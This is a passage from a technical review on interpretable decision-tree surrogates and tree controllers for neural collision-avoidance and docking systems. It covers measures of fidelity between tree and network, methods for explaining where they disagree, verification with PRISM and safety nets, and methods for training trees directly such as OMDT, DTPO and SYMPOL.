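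4. Turn each leaf that predicts "differ" into a rule, and merge repeated conditions on the same input into one range.

For a surrogate, the engineer would compare the tree with the network on states from normal operation. Suppose again that the invented network follows the short program exactly, that 20 seconds are left, and that all altitudes and climb rates are equally common. The four-leaf tree then disagrees with the network in 18.3% of states. Two rules, written by hand here, describe much of this region:

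- If the intruder is more than 600 feet above and the aircraft is climbing faster than 1,000 feet per minute, the tree gives *climb* but the network usually gives *descend*.
- If the intruder is less than 400 feet below and the aircraft is descending faster than 1,000 feet per minute, the tree gives *climb* but the network usually gives *descend*.

Together the rules cover 61% of the disagreements, and 93% of the states they cover are disagreements. A pilot who learned the tree and both exceptions would predict the network correctly in 91.9% of these states, compared with 81.7% for the tree alone. With 10 seconds left, however, the rule for descending aircraft would be right only 73% of the time, because the aircraft has less time to pass the intruder's altitude.

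Both rules give the network's action, unlike DeltaXplainer's rules. Rida and colleagues compared classifiers with only two possible outputs, so a reader who knows one classifier's output and that the other's differs can work out the other's. With three actions, knowing that the tree is wrong still leaves two possibilities for the network's action.

The researchers tested DeltaXplainer on pairs of random forests. One forest was trained on the first part of a data set, and the other on the same part plus further records that they had altered. The table shows averages over ten runs on electricity-pricing data. Recall is the share of disagreements that the rules cover, and precision is the share of records covered by the rules on which the forests disagree.

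| Alteration | Minimum leaf size | Rules | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 1 record | 61.5 | 39% | 39% |
| Random noise | 1% of records | 2.0 | 25% | 52% |
| Shuffled values | 1 record | 549.6 | 51% | 55% |
| Shuffled values | 1% of records | 30.3 | 51% | 57% |
| Fixed shift | 1 record | 45.0 | 84% | 86% |
| Fixed shift | 1% of records | 7.5 | 82% | 86% |

DeltaXplainer works well when the disagreements form compact blocks, as they do after a fixed shift. On one version of a synthetic loan data set, a single rule with two conditions caught all of them. After random noise, two short rules missed three-quarters of the disagreements on the electricity data. With the same minimum leaf size, the method found no rules on the loan data.

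The noise results imply that the two forests disagreed on only about 5% of the electricity records, which is how often a surrogate with 95% fidelity disagrees with the model it approximates. The two short rules were 95% accurate, but a rule set that always predicted agreement would have been about as accurate.

A leaf predicts "differ" only if more than half its records differ. The hypothetical tree with 60% fidelity in critical states disagrees with the network in 40% of them, so a leaf containing exactly those states would predict "agree", and the engineer would get no rule for the states that matter most. A leaf containing only the critical disagreements would fall below a minimum leaf size of 1%, since they make up 0.8% of the time. Engineers could avoid both problems by sampling more critical states and printing each leaf's disagreement rate instead of "agree" or "differ".

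Rida and colleagues also mention a method by Nair and colleagues that fits a set of rules to each of two models and compares the sets. An engineer who used it to compare a surrogate with its network would have to fit a second surrogate to the network, and that second surrogate would have its own errors.

### Differences in words

A language model can describe the differences in prose. In *VERBA*, Doda, Javaji and Zhu (2025) gave a language model a sample of inputs with two classifiers' outputs and asked it to explain where the classifiers differ. They then gave another language model the explanation, new inputs and one classifier's outputs, and asked it to predict the other classifier's outputs. They scored these predictions separately for inputs on which the classifiers agreed and inputs on which the classifiers differed.

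On data about blood donors, Doda and colleagues compared pairs of decision trees that differed on 20% to 25% of inputs. When Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the explanations, predictions based on them were right for 83% of the inputs on which the trees agreed and 70% of those on which they differed. Doda and colleagues report an overall accuracy of up to 80% for decision trees, but someone with no explanation could score between 75% and 80% by assuming that the two trees always agree. When Gemini also saw the structure of both trees, accuracy rose to 94% where the trees agreed and 75% where they differed, which does improve on that assumption.

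If the surrogate is faithful, such an explanation could do more harm than good. Suppose the surrogate matches a two-action controller in 95% of states and the rates of 83% and 70% still apply. Accuracy would be about 82%, compared with 95% for someone who always trusted the surrogate, and fewer than one in five predicted differences would be real. Even with the better rates, accuracy would reach only 93%. An explanation of rare differences has to cause very few false alarms, and a general description is likely to cause many.

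### Showing the two policies parting

Engineers can also show operators examples instead of rules. Amitai and Amir (2021), in *I Don't Think So*, developed an algorithm that compares two trained agents and produces short clips of them acting differently:

1. Let one agent control the simulator, and query the other for its action at every step.
2. When the actions differ, save the state and let the other agent take over for a few steps.
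3. Return to the saved state and continue with the original agent until the next disagreement.
4. After ten episodes, rank the disagreements by how much the value of the two end states differs, according to the agents' own Q-values.
5. Show the five highest-ranked disagreements, leaving out near-duplicates, with both agents on the screen at once.

The software then swaps the agents' roles and repeats the process, because each agent reaches different situations. *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021) collects disagreements in the same way and records the state each agent ends up in.

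In user studies with a frog-crossing game and simulated highway driving, Amitai and Amir compared their disagreement clips with an earlier method that selects important moments for each agent separately. People who watched the disagreement clips were significantly better at identifying the stronger agent, and did at least as well at recognising how the agents' behaviour differed. The earlier method is weak for comparisons because it may select the same moments for two good agents and show them acting identically.

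The participants compared agents and did not have to predict their actions, so the benefit for an operator is uncertain. The ranking also suits a buyer choosing between two agents better than it suits a pilot. Amitai and Amir deliberately rank disagreements low when they lead to equally good outcomes, such as overtaking on the left or the right. In the earlier example of two level aircraft, the opposite manoeuvres would score zero because both pass the intruder at the same distance, but few disagreements would surprise a pilot more. For training operators, ranking disagreements by how different the manoeuvres look, with extra weight for dangerous ones, would make more sense.

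A surrogate tree fitted to actions also has no Q-values, so an engineer would have to use the controller's values for both end states. Those values may be wrong in an emergency.

### Labelling each leaf

A simpler remedy is to print each leaf's fidelity next to its action. The table shows this for the three leaves of the invented tree that apply when 20 seconds are left.

| Leaf (invented data) | Action | Share of states | Fidelity |
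|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder level or below | climb | 50% | 79.2% |
| Intruder above, own climb rate over 1,000 | climb | 15% | 58.3% |
| Intruder above, own climb rate 1,000 or less | descend | 35% | 95.2% |
| All three | | 100% | 81.7% |

A pilot can see that the *descend* leaf is reliable and that the smaller *climb* leaf matches the network in only 58.3% of its states. Under the unaided accuracies assumed in the reliance model, a pilot without the tree would predict the network correctly in about 66% of the states in the *climb* leaf. The engineer could therefore replace that leaf's action with "not described". The tree as a whole would then give an action in 85% of these states, with a fidelity of 85.8% where it does, and it would no longer give *climb* for the intruder 800 feet above.

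The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes a related idea in which a readable model covers one region of the inputs and another model handles the rest. A surrogate with gaps differs because the network makes every decision, and the gaps only mark where the operator has no description of the network's behavior.

Each label also needs a sample count, because a leaf can look perfect by chance. The multi-agent study from 2026 had 20,000 test records and about 1,801 leaves per tree, or roughly 11 records per leaf. If the network chose the leaf's action in all 11, the leaf's true fidelity could still plausibly be as low as 76%. A claim of at least 95% fidelity needs 59 matches in a row, and a claim of at least 99% needs 299. If 7 of 12 records match, true fidelity could be from 28% to 85%.

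An engineer with a simulator can collect more records for a leaf that has few. These should be records not used to build the tree, because CART selects splits that make the leaves look pure on the training data. They should also come from normal operation or a stated set of emergencies.

The main weakness of a leaf label is that it is an average over the whole leaf. All the errors in the 95.2% leaf occur when the aircraft is climbing and the intruder is only slightly above. The tree is always wrong in these cases, and the label may make a pilot more confident when they occur. Adding a question about climbing would separate most of these cases from the rest of the leaf, but it would also make the tree larger.

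It is also unclear how operators would use the labels. Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, list fidelity among the things a surrogate tree leaves unspecified, so a label fills a known gap. They also warn that a full list of an explanation's limitations can overwhelm readers and may erode their trust. Four percentages on a four-leaf tree seem manageable, but 312 on the docking tree would be too many. Marking a weak leaf is, however, meant to reduce trust somewhat. Xuan and colleagues propose pairing explanations that fill each other's gaps, but have not yet tested this on people. A "not described" leaf might pair well with a clip of the network descending where the tree gives *climb*.

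### Running the tree beside the controller

A comparator runs the tree and the network on the current state and flags any difference as it occurs. The docking display for developers similarly shades the moments when the tree's command differs from the network's. Unlike a rule or a label, a comparator flags every difference, however scattered the disagreements are.

The number of flags depends on how often the controller updates its advice. Systems in the ACAS X family do so about once a second, according to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*. If the invented controller does the same and the tree disagrees with it 5% of the time, the comparator raises 180 flags an hour. If each disagreement lasts ten seconds, these flags form 18 episodes, and a light comes on every 200 seconds on average. If each lasts one second, a light comes on every 20 seconds. If engineers measured the 5% only during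 encounters, the flags would appear only during encounters, when the pilot is busiest.

Most flags would concern harmless differences. For the hypothetical tree with 60% fidelity in critical states, about 29 of the 180 flags would come from critical states. Pilots might learn to ignore a light that doesn't matter five times out of six. The comparator could omit the flag when the network's Q-values for the two actions are close, which would leave about three episodes an hour. Pilots would then get no help with harmless disagreements, which can still surprise them and make them suspect a fault.

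A flag also comes too late to help the pilot anticipate an advisory. Suppose the invented aircraft is climbing at 1,200 feet per minute with an intruder 1,000 feet above and 40 seconds to go. For the next ten seconds neither the tree nor the network gives any advice, so the comparator raises no flag. With 30 seconds left, the intruder is 800 feet above. The tree gives *climb*, the network gives *descend*, and the flag appears together with the advisory. By then the pilot has spent ten seconds preparing to climb, and the display already shows that this was wrong.

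At that point the flag can only help the pilot interpret the advisory. The software could run a separate copy of the network on the same inputs to distinguish an error in the tree from a faulty controller. If the copy also gives *descend*, the hardware is probably working and the tree has probably mispredicted the network's output. This check would miss a faulty sensor, because both copies would receive the same bad reading.

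A comparator that looks ahead could warn the pilot earlier. At 40 seconds, the software would copy the current state, simulate the next ten seconds and find that the tree and the network will disagree. Computing time is unlikely to be the obstacle. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, the VerticalCAS networks and their correction table took about 46 microseconds per decision on a workstation processor. At that speed, simulating 100 futures of ten decisions each would take about 0.05 seconds, although aircraft hardware is slower.

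The forecast's accuracy would depend on the path it assumes for the intruder, which may turn or climb. The forecast would also give the pilot more to read just before an advisory, and EASA sees no benefit in real-time explanations when time is critical. A look-ahead comparator therefore seems better suited to a ship approaching a berth, or to replaying an encounter in training.

### A proof about the tree

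Samples and comparators can find disagreements but can't show that none remain. Formal verification can prove statements about every state of a model. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* applies it to trees extracted from the networks of simulated drones that exchange messages while searching for three targets on a 20-by-20 grid.

In the main test with five drones, the trees matched the networks in 97.9% of test records. The researchers translated the trees into a model for PRISM, a program that computes the probability of events in a random process. The model met the required limit for 16 of the 18 properties they checked, including all five safety properties. They also ran the original networks for 10,000 simulated episodes. The table compares some of the results.

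| Property | Required | Model built from trees | Networks in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any collision | at most 1% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Leaving the permitted area | at most 5% | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| Always keeping minimum separation | at least 95% | 97.2% | 97.8% |
| Capturing at least one target | at least 95% | 97.8% | 98.4% |
| Capturing all three targets in 200 steps | at least 50% | 43.8% | 48.2% |

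A result about the trees covers the networks only if something limits how much the two can differ. The paper states such a limit. If p is the probability of a bad event under the tree, ε the rate of disagreement and H the number of steps in an episode, the probability under the network is at most:

```
p + H × ε
```

The tree and network behave identically until their first disagreement, after which anything may happen. The chance of at least one disagreement in H steps is at most H times the chance per step. Adding this to the network's own collision probability gives an upper limit of 0.003 + 200 × 0.021, or about 4.2, for the tree. A limit above 1 is useless for a probability, as the paper acknowledges. To guarantee a collision probability of at most 1% in this way, the tree could disagree with the network only once in about 29,000 decisions, a fidelity of 99.9965%. If ε is the disagreement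 rate of a single drone's tree, five drones would need even higher fidelity.

In the PRISM model, each leaf takes its own action with a probability equal to its measured purity and otherwise takes another action at random, so the model isn't an exact copy of the trees either. It treats disagreement between the tree and the network as random, whereas a network that always picks its most probable action would depart from the tree every time the drone returned to a state where the two disagree.

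The model also represents the other drones by statistics from 1,000 simulated episodes. For seven drones, the paper calculates that the possible errors in these statistics add up to 1.68 percentage points over all 21 pairs. That alone exceeds the 1% limit, although the paper claims that the total stays well below it.

The best evidence that collisions are rare under the networks is therefore the simulation of the networks themselves, which doesn't depend on the trees. Over 10,000 episodes, the collision rate was 0.2%, with a margin of error of about 0.09 percentage points, so the rate is well under 1% for the random starting positions used. Clustered starting positions could produce different results, and the paper excludes them from its claims.

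The researchers found that only 7% of the disagreements between the trees and the networks occurred within two cells of another drone, while 68% occurred where at least three other drones were in communication range. They use this to explain why the collision figures match better than those for capturing targets. The evidence would be stronger if they had reported how often drones come that close. If drones spend 7% of their time within two cells of each other, the trees are no more faithful there than elsewhere.

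For human auditors, the paper suggests extracting small subtrees of 8 to 15 nodes that lead to the collision-prone leaves. These subtrees would be a sensible starting point for training material, provided that each leaf is labelled with its own fidelity.

### Proving agreement leaf by leaf

A verification tool could instead check that the network gives the same action as the tree, which is what an operator needs to know. In a tree that tests one input at a time, each leaf covers a box of states defined by a range for every input. The tool can search that box for any state in which the network chooses a different action from the leaf. If none exists, the leaf matches the network everywhere in the box, including in states that no simulation has visited.

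Suppose the invented network follows the short program whenever 30 seconds or less remain. If the intruder is above and the aircraft is level or descending, the gap at closest approach is always positive, so the network always gives *descend*. If the intruder is level or below and the aircraft is level or climbing, it always gives *climb*. On a uniform grid, these two boxes contain half of the states with 30 seconds or less remaining, and an engineer could label both leaves "always". In the other half, the aircraft is moving towards the intruder's altitude and the action depends on the exact numbers. An accurate small tree would mark that half "not described" or refer the pilot to a display of the gap.

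None of the studies described here tests such a tree on a neural controller, and checking the boxes could take a long time. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* cites a proof by Vidal and Schiffer that even deciding whether a single tree is equivalent to an ensemble of trees is NP-hard, so the time required may grow very quickly with size. Verifying neural networks is also NP-hard, but small networks with few inputs can still be checked, as the VerticalCAS analysis showed.

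*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* describes how Damour and colleagues compared a network with a known table for a drone collision-avoidance system. They divided part of the state space into 304,000 boxes and used verification tools to check whether the network's possible advisories in each box were consistent with the table's. The boxes covered only one value of the time input and one fixed speed for each aircraft.

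### Why a known table makes this easier

Damour and colleagues stored the table's entries for every box that failed the check. During operation, the software first checks whether the current state is in one of the stored boxes. If it is, the software uses the table's advisory. Otherwise, it uses the network's. This combination is called a safety net.

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* builds newer versions for VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS, a companion system that gives turn advisories. The researchers ran the networks on every grid point in the tables and stored all the mismatches.

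| System | Networks | Grid points matched by the networks | Stored exceptions (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HorizontalCAS | 40 | 99.65% | about 7,500 |
| VerticalCAS | 9 | 97.77% | about 814,000 |

By construction, the combined system reproduces the table at every grid point, and a worse network only needs a longer list of exceptions. The guarantee doesn't cover states between grid points, which the software rounds to the nearest point, although the boxes of Damour and colleagues do cover these states.

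A pilot can't learn 814,000 exceptions, even though a computer can search them in microseconds. A description with a fidelity of almost 98% may still have this many. An engineer could fit rules to such a list, as DeltaXplainer does, but the rules would probably miss many isolated points.

The safety net works because the table defines the correct advisory by convention, so any difference counts as a network error. But Julian and colleagues found that their network outperformed the table it imitated on most safety and operational measures in simulated encounters. They attribute this to the network's smooth outputs, which avoid the artefacts of interpolating between grid points. Restoring the table's advisory therefore makes the system conform to its specification, but doesn't necessarily make it safer.

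A controller trained by reinforcement learning usually has no such table, and a surrogate tree can't replace it. The tree approximates the network, so when they differ, the tree is normally wrong. Software that treated the tree as the reference would overrule the network wherever the two differ, and the tree would in effect be the controller.

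## Using the readable policy as the controller

Engineers can also remove the network and let the tree control the system. The divergence region then disappears, so they don't have to search for exceptions or label leaves, but they lose any advantage the network had over the tree.

### The argument for replacement

The best-known general argument is in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018). A second model that explains the first must be wrong somewhere, because a perfectly faithful one would equal the original and make it unnecessary. If the explanation agrees with the original 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time, and because users don't know when, they can trust neither model. Engineers looking for a fault also have to check two models instead of one.

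The argument also requires a readable model that performs about as well as the black box. Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for structured data with meaningful inputs. In one of her examples, three rules about age and past crimes predict re-arrest as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary system with more than 130 inputs. In another, the performance of algorithms for predicting failures in New York's power grid differed by at most 1% on a fixed data set. Being able to read the models helped more than the choice of algorithm, because it exposed problems in the data. She concedes that deep learning has major advantages in computer vision, and that some high-stakes task may need a black box, though she has not come across such a task.

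Her examples are mostly separate predictions, but a controller's errors can build up from one state to the next. A tree that describes a network fairly well may therefore work badly as a controller, as VIPER's tree did in the larger StarCraft battle.

The invented four-leaf tree would also be a dangerous controller, because it would order a climb towards the intruder 800 feet above. With *gap* (the relative altitude at closest approach) as an input, however, a three-leaf tree loses no performance. Whether this task has a trade-off between readability and performance therefore depends on the inputs, which supports Rudin's condition about meaningful inputs.

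### Finding the best small tree for a known problem

A tree used as the controller only has to perform the task well enough, so it can be smaller than a tree that has to match another controller's decisions. *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* illustrates this with a robot in a slippery maze. The best policy reaches the exit in 12.8 steps on average and needs a tree of depth 4. A tree of depth 2 takes a slightly different route and averages 13.3 steps.

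Vos and Verwer (2023), in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, search for such trees directly. A Markov decision process (MDP) is a complete description of a decision problem: its states, actions, rewards, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. Their method, OMDT, turns the search into a problem for a standard optimisation program. Let x(s, a) be how often the system takes action a in state s, with later steps counting for less by the discount factor γ. The program solves:

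```
maximise   sum over all s and a of x(s, a) × reward(s, a)
so that, for every state s:
  sum over a of x(s, a) = chance of starting in s + γ × arrivals in s
  x(s, a) = 0 unless the tree gives action a in state s
```

Further conditions ensure that the policy is a decision tree of limited size. As the program finds better trees, it also lowers an upper bound on the return of any tree of that size. When the best tree's return equals this bound, the program has proved that no better tree of that size exists.

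The table compares trees with at most seven questions on six of the 13 problems tested. A score of 0 means the tree did as well as random actions, and 1 means it did as well as the best policy of any size. VIPER imitated an optimal policy. Each method could run for up to two hours.

| Problem | States | VIPER | OMDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackjack | 533 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3D navigation | 125 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
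| Frozen lake, 4 × 4 | 16 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| Frozen lake, 12 × 12 | 144 | 0.19 | 0.68 |
| Tiger chasing an antelope | 626 | −0.10 | 0.52 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 2,424 | 0.80 | 0.43 |

OMDT came close to the best possible policy on eight of the 13 problems, and proved its tree optimal for its size on seven of those eight. In 3D navigation, its seven-question tree did as well as a 68-question tree that exactly copied an optimal policy. Vos and Verwer conclude that small problems involve no trade-off between performance and interpretability. But on the other five problems, OMDT scored only 0.43 to 0.70. It ran out of time on all five, so better small trees may exist, and VIPER found one for tic-tac-toe.

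In the frozen-lake problem, an agent must cross a slippery grid without falling into holes. On the largest grid, VIPER used some of its leaves for an area that the optimal policy often crosses but VIPER's own tree never reaches. Those leaves would be useful in a description of the optimal policy, but they are wasted when the tree is the controller.

### Training a tree in a simulator

For many systems, engineers have a simulator but no complete table of probabilities. Decision tree policy optimisation (DTPO), described by Vos and Verwer (2024) in *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, needs only the simulator. It works as follows:

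1. Start with a tree that has a single leaf and chooses every action with equal probability.
2. Let the tree control the simulator for 10,000 steps, and record the states, actions and rewards.
3. Estimate each action's advantage, meaning how much better it turned out than expected. A neural network supplies the expectations, but only during training.
4. For each recorded state, calculate new target probabilities that favour actions with a positive advantage.
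5. Fit a new tree to these targets, and keep it only if it improves the training objective.
6. Every ten rounds, test a copy of the tree in which each leaf always takes its most probable action.
7. After 1,500 rounds, return the copy that performed best.

Suppose the invented controller starts with a probability of one-third for each action and tries *climb* in some state. If *climb* has an advantage of 1, its target probability in that state rises to 58%. If the advantage is −1, the target falls to 16%. The new tree groups states with similar targets, so its questions are based on experience instead of a network's choices.

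The next table gives average returns for trees with at most 16 leaves and for neural networks trained with DQN and PPO. VIPER trained its trees to imitate the DQN networks.

| Task | VIPER tree | DTPO tree | DQN | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 367.1 | 493.8 | 305.6 | 492.6 |
| Cart-pole, pole starts hanging down | 444.0 | 413.6 | 599.1 | 517.1 |
| Pendulum, two actions | −207.5 | −628.5 | −153.8 | −149.3 |
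| 3D navigation | 0.0 | 49.3 | 0.0 | 53.2 |
| Frozen lake, 12 × 12 | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.01 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

Neither way of obtaining a tree is better on every task. VIPER fails when its teacher fails, as in 3D navigation, while DTPO can settle on a poor policy by itself, as on the pendulum. Vos and Verwer report that one of the tree methods beat both networks on four of 17 tasks, but by no more than about one standard error, so these results are better regarded as ties.

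### Making a network ask the questions

*Iterative bounding* lets a neural network learn a tree by changing the network's inputs. In *Iterative Bounding MDPs*, Topin, Milani and colleagues (2021) give the policy a range for each input instead of its actual value. In the invented example, the policy would start with a range of 0 to 40 seconds for time, −1,000 to +1,000 feet for relative altitude, and so on. It can then either act or test an input against a threshold, which incurs a small penalty. If it tests whether more than 30 seconds remain and the answer is no, the range for time shrinks to 0–30 seconds. After an action, all the ranges reset.

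The policy depends only on these ranges, so it always starts with the same question and takes the same next step after a given answer. An engineer can write down the tree by following both answers to every question, and the network is then no longer needed. The penalty discourages unnecessary questions.

Topin and colleagues tested this on a production task in which some items require others. Their best version matched VIPER's return with trees that had an average depth of 3.9 instead of 6.0. In a second task, set on a road with potholes, it earned 49.2 out of a possible 50, compared with 46.3 for VIPER, with trees of similar depth.

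Later results were less encouraging. In *Limits of Actor-Critic Algorithms for Decision Tree Policies Learning in IBMDPs*, Kohler, Akrour and Preux (2023) built seven tiny classification tasks, each with 16 data points that three questions could sort perfectly. None of the algorithms they tried consistently found the best tree. They attribute the failures mainly to neural networks' errors in approximating the policy or its values. Learning a good policy without seeing the full state is still an open problem.

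### Newer methods and harder tasks

In *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024) train a tree with the same gradient methods used for neural networks. Trees are hard to train this way because the answer at each split jumps from no to yes at a threshold. Their method, SYMPOL, uses these hard answers when the tree acts but calculates the updates as if the change were gradual. The "imitation tree" in the table is a depth-8 tree extracted from the network with a form of DAgger.

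| Task | SYMPOL tree | Imitation tree | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 500 | 476 | 500 |
| Mountain car, continuous | 94 | 96 | 95 |
| Pendulum, continuous | −323 | −854 | −191 |
| LunarLander | −57 | −150 | 241 |
| Grid with lava | 0.953 | 0.799 | 0.760 |

SYMPOL performed no worse than the network on cart-pole and better on the lava grid, but it failed badly at landing a spacecraft. Marton and colleagues suggest that trees suit tasks with distinct categories better than tasks governed by physical relationships. That would make trees less suitable for aircraft and ships, where distance, speed and time combine continuously. Kohler and colleagues also compared policy classes and found that none was best on every task.

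Exact methods have also improved. dtPAYNT, the tool in *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis*, did about as well as OMDT on small problems. It did at least as well on every larger one, and often much better. On one communication protocol, it found a tree with ten questions that achieved more than 93% of the possible improvement over random actions. An exact copy of the optimal policy was about 38 times larger.

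The invented controller would be within the range of these larger problems, which had up to 10,000 states. It has 9,471, with altitude in steps of 100 feet, climb rate in steps of 500 feet per minute and time in seconds. The collision-avoidance table that Julian and colleagues compressed has 120 million. dtPAYNT handled some problems with about a million states, but only where a very small tree was good enough.

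### Trees too large to read and inputs without meaning

Some tasks need trees with more leaves than an operator can follow. In Vos and Verwer's experiments, nearly optimal control took four leaves for the ordinary cart-pole task. The version in which the pole starts hanging down took 64 leaves according to the text and 128 according to a figure caption. They think even a tree limited to 32 leaves may be too large to interpret completely. SYMPOL's trees averaged about 26 leaves, more than the largest tree of known size in the reading studies.

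Shrinking a large tree after it is built works in some cases. dtPAYNT replaced branches of an existing tree with smaller ones, allowing a 1% loss in performance. This cut one tree from 236 questions to 22, but another only from 841 to 452, which is still far too many to learn. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) applies systematic pruning to trees distilled from networks, and *dtControl2+ε* (2026) trades some optimality for explainability.

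A small tree also helps a reader only if its inputs are meaningful. Vos and Verwer left out image-based tasks because each input would be a single pixel, and a reader learns little from a test of one pixel's brightness. *Towards Automated Semantic Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning via Vision-Language Models* (2025) notes that earlier tree methods needed structured inputs or hand-designed features, and proposes that models that process both images and text supply meaningful variables.

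A readable controller can still be hard to predict if a neural network supplies its inputs. Suppose a network estimates the distance to another ship from a camera image, and a tree orders a turn when that estimate is below 400 metres. If the ship is 300 metres away but the network estimates 500, the tree will not order a turn. An officer who knows the tree and judges the distance correctly will predict a turn that doesn't happen.

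### What a proof covers when the tree is in control

When the tree is the controller, a proof about the tree doesn't have to allow for disagreement with a network. In the drone study, that allowance made the upper bound on collision probability useless. If the trees fly the drones, the allowance is zero and the bound is the collision probability calculated for the trees. That calculation still depends on how accurately the model represents the other drones and the environment.

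A tree's decisions are also easier to explain. Kohler and colleagues cite work by Barceló and colleagues on the computing time needed to answer questions about why a model made a decision. For trees, the time needed to answer several such questions grows only moderately with the model's size. Under standard assumptions, no algorithm can achieve this for neural networks with several layers.

A verification program would quickly reject the invented four-leaf tree because it can command a climb straight into an intruder. Since the tree is now the controller, this is a fault in the system, and correcting the tree fixes it. When the tree only described the network, the fault might have been in the description alone.

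People can also find a policy's faults by reading it. Marton and colleagues trained a tree to cross a grid containing lava and reach a goal that was always in the same corner. The tree earned nearly the full reward, but reading its questions showed that it had only learned to follow the wall and avoid lava. It got stuck when the researchers moved the goal or the lava. Neural networks trained on the same grid failed in the same way, but nobody could have found the fault by reading their weights. The researchers retrained the tree with random positions, and it succeeded. This is good evidence for Rudin's view that a readable model is easier to improve.

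### When a stronger network is the better choice

Replacing the network with the tree makes sense if the errors this prevents in operators' predictions matter more than the performance it loses. In the earlier reliance example, operators predicted 92.5% of the network's actions correctly with a description that was 95% faithful. If the tree were in control and they relied on it equally often, they would predict 97% correctly, which is 45 more correct predictions per 1,000. Suppose the tree also causes one extra near-collision per 1,000 decisions. Replacement reduces near-collisions only if more than one in 45 of the prevented errors would have caused a near-collision.

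That may be plausible when a pilot has to carry out each advisory within seconds, since hesitation can be dangerous. It is less plausible for a ship that docks itself while an officer watches, because most of the officer's wrong predictions would not affect the ship. In that case, the stronger network with an imperfect description is probably safer, provided the officer knows where the description fails.

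Replacing the network with the tree improves prediction most when the tree is very small, which is also when it is most likely to control badly. With the invented reading error of 2% per question, putting a four-leaf tree in control raises correct predictions from 86.0% to 96.0%. For a 64-leaf tree, the increase is only from 88.0% to 88.6%, because the tree already described the network faithfully and most of the remaining errors are the reader's.

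For problems with few states, or with inputs that already capture the important relationships, engineers should try a readable controller before settling for a description of a neural network. The trees tested so far perform too poorly to replace the network on tasks like LunarLander.

### Surprises that remain

Even with the tree in control, faulty measurements can surprise the pilot. OMDT assumes that the controller observes the state exactly. Suppose the intruder is really 25 feet above, and the altitude reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 50 feet. The reading will put the intruder level or below about 31% of the time. When that happens and the aircraft is flying level with 20 seconds left, the tree gives *climb* instead of *descend*, and the advice may change from one second to the next. A pilot can predict each change from the same readings, but not by looking out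 of the window.

Some readable policies are random by design. To keep trees small, dtPAYNT can let a leaf choose at random among the available actions. It also chooses at random when a leaf's action is unavailable in the current state. For one problem with a million states, it found an optimal tree with no questions, just one action and a random choice wherever that action was unavailable. A reader can't predict from this tree what the system will do in those states. Engineers can avoid this by requiring one definite action in every state, but this usually makes the tree larger.

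A tree also gives the next action without predicting its result. On the frozen lake, an agent that tries to move up may slide left or right instead. In the air, the intruder may turn or climb, and the pilot has to predict this without the tree.
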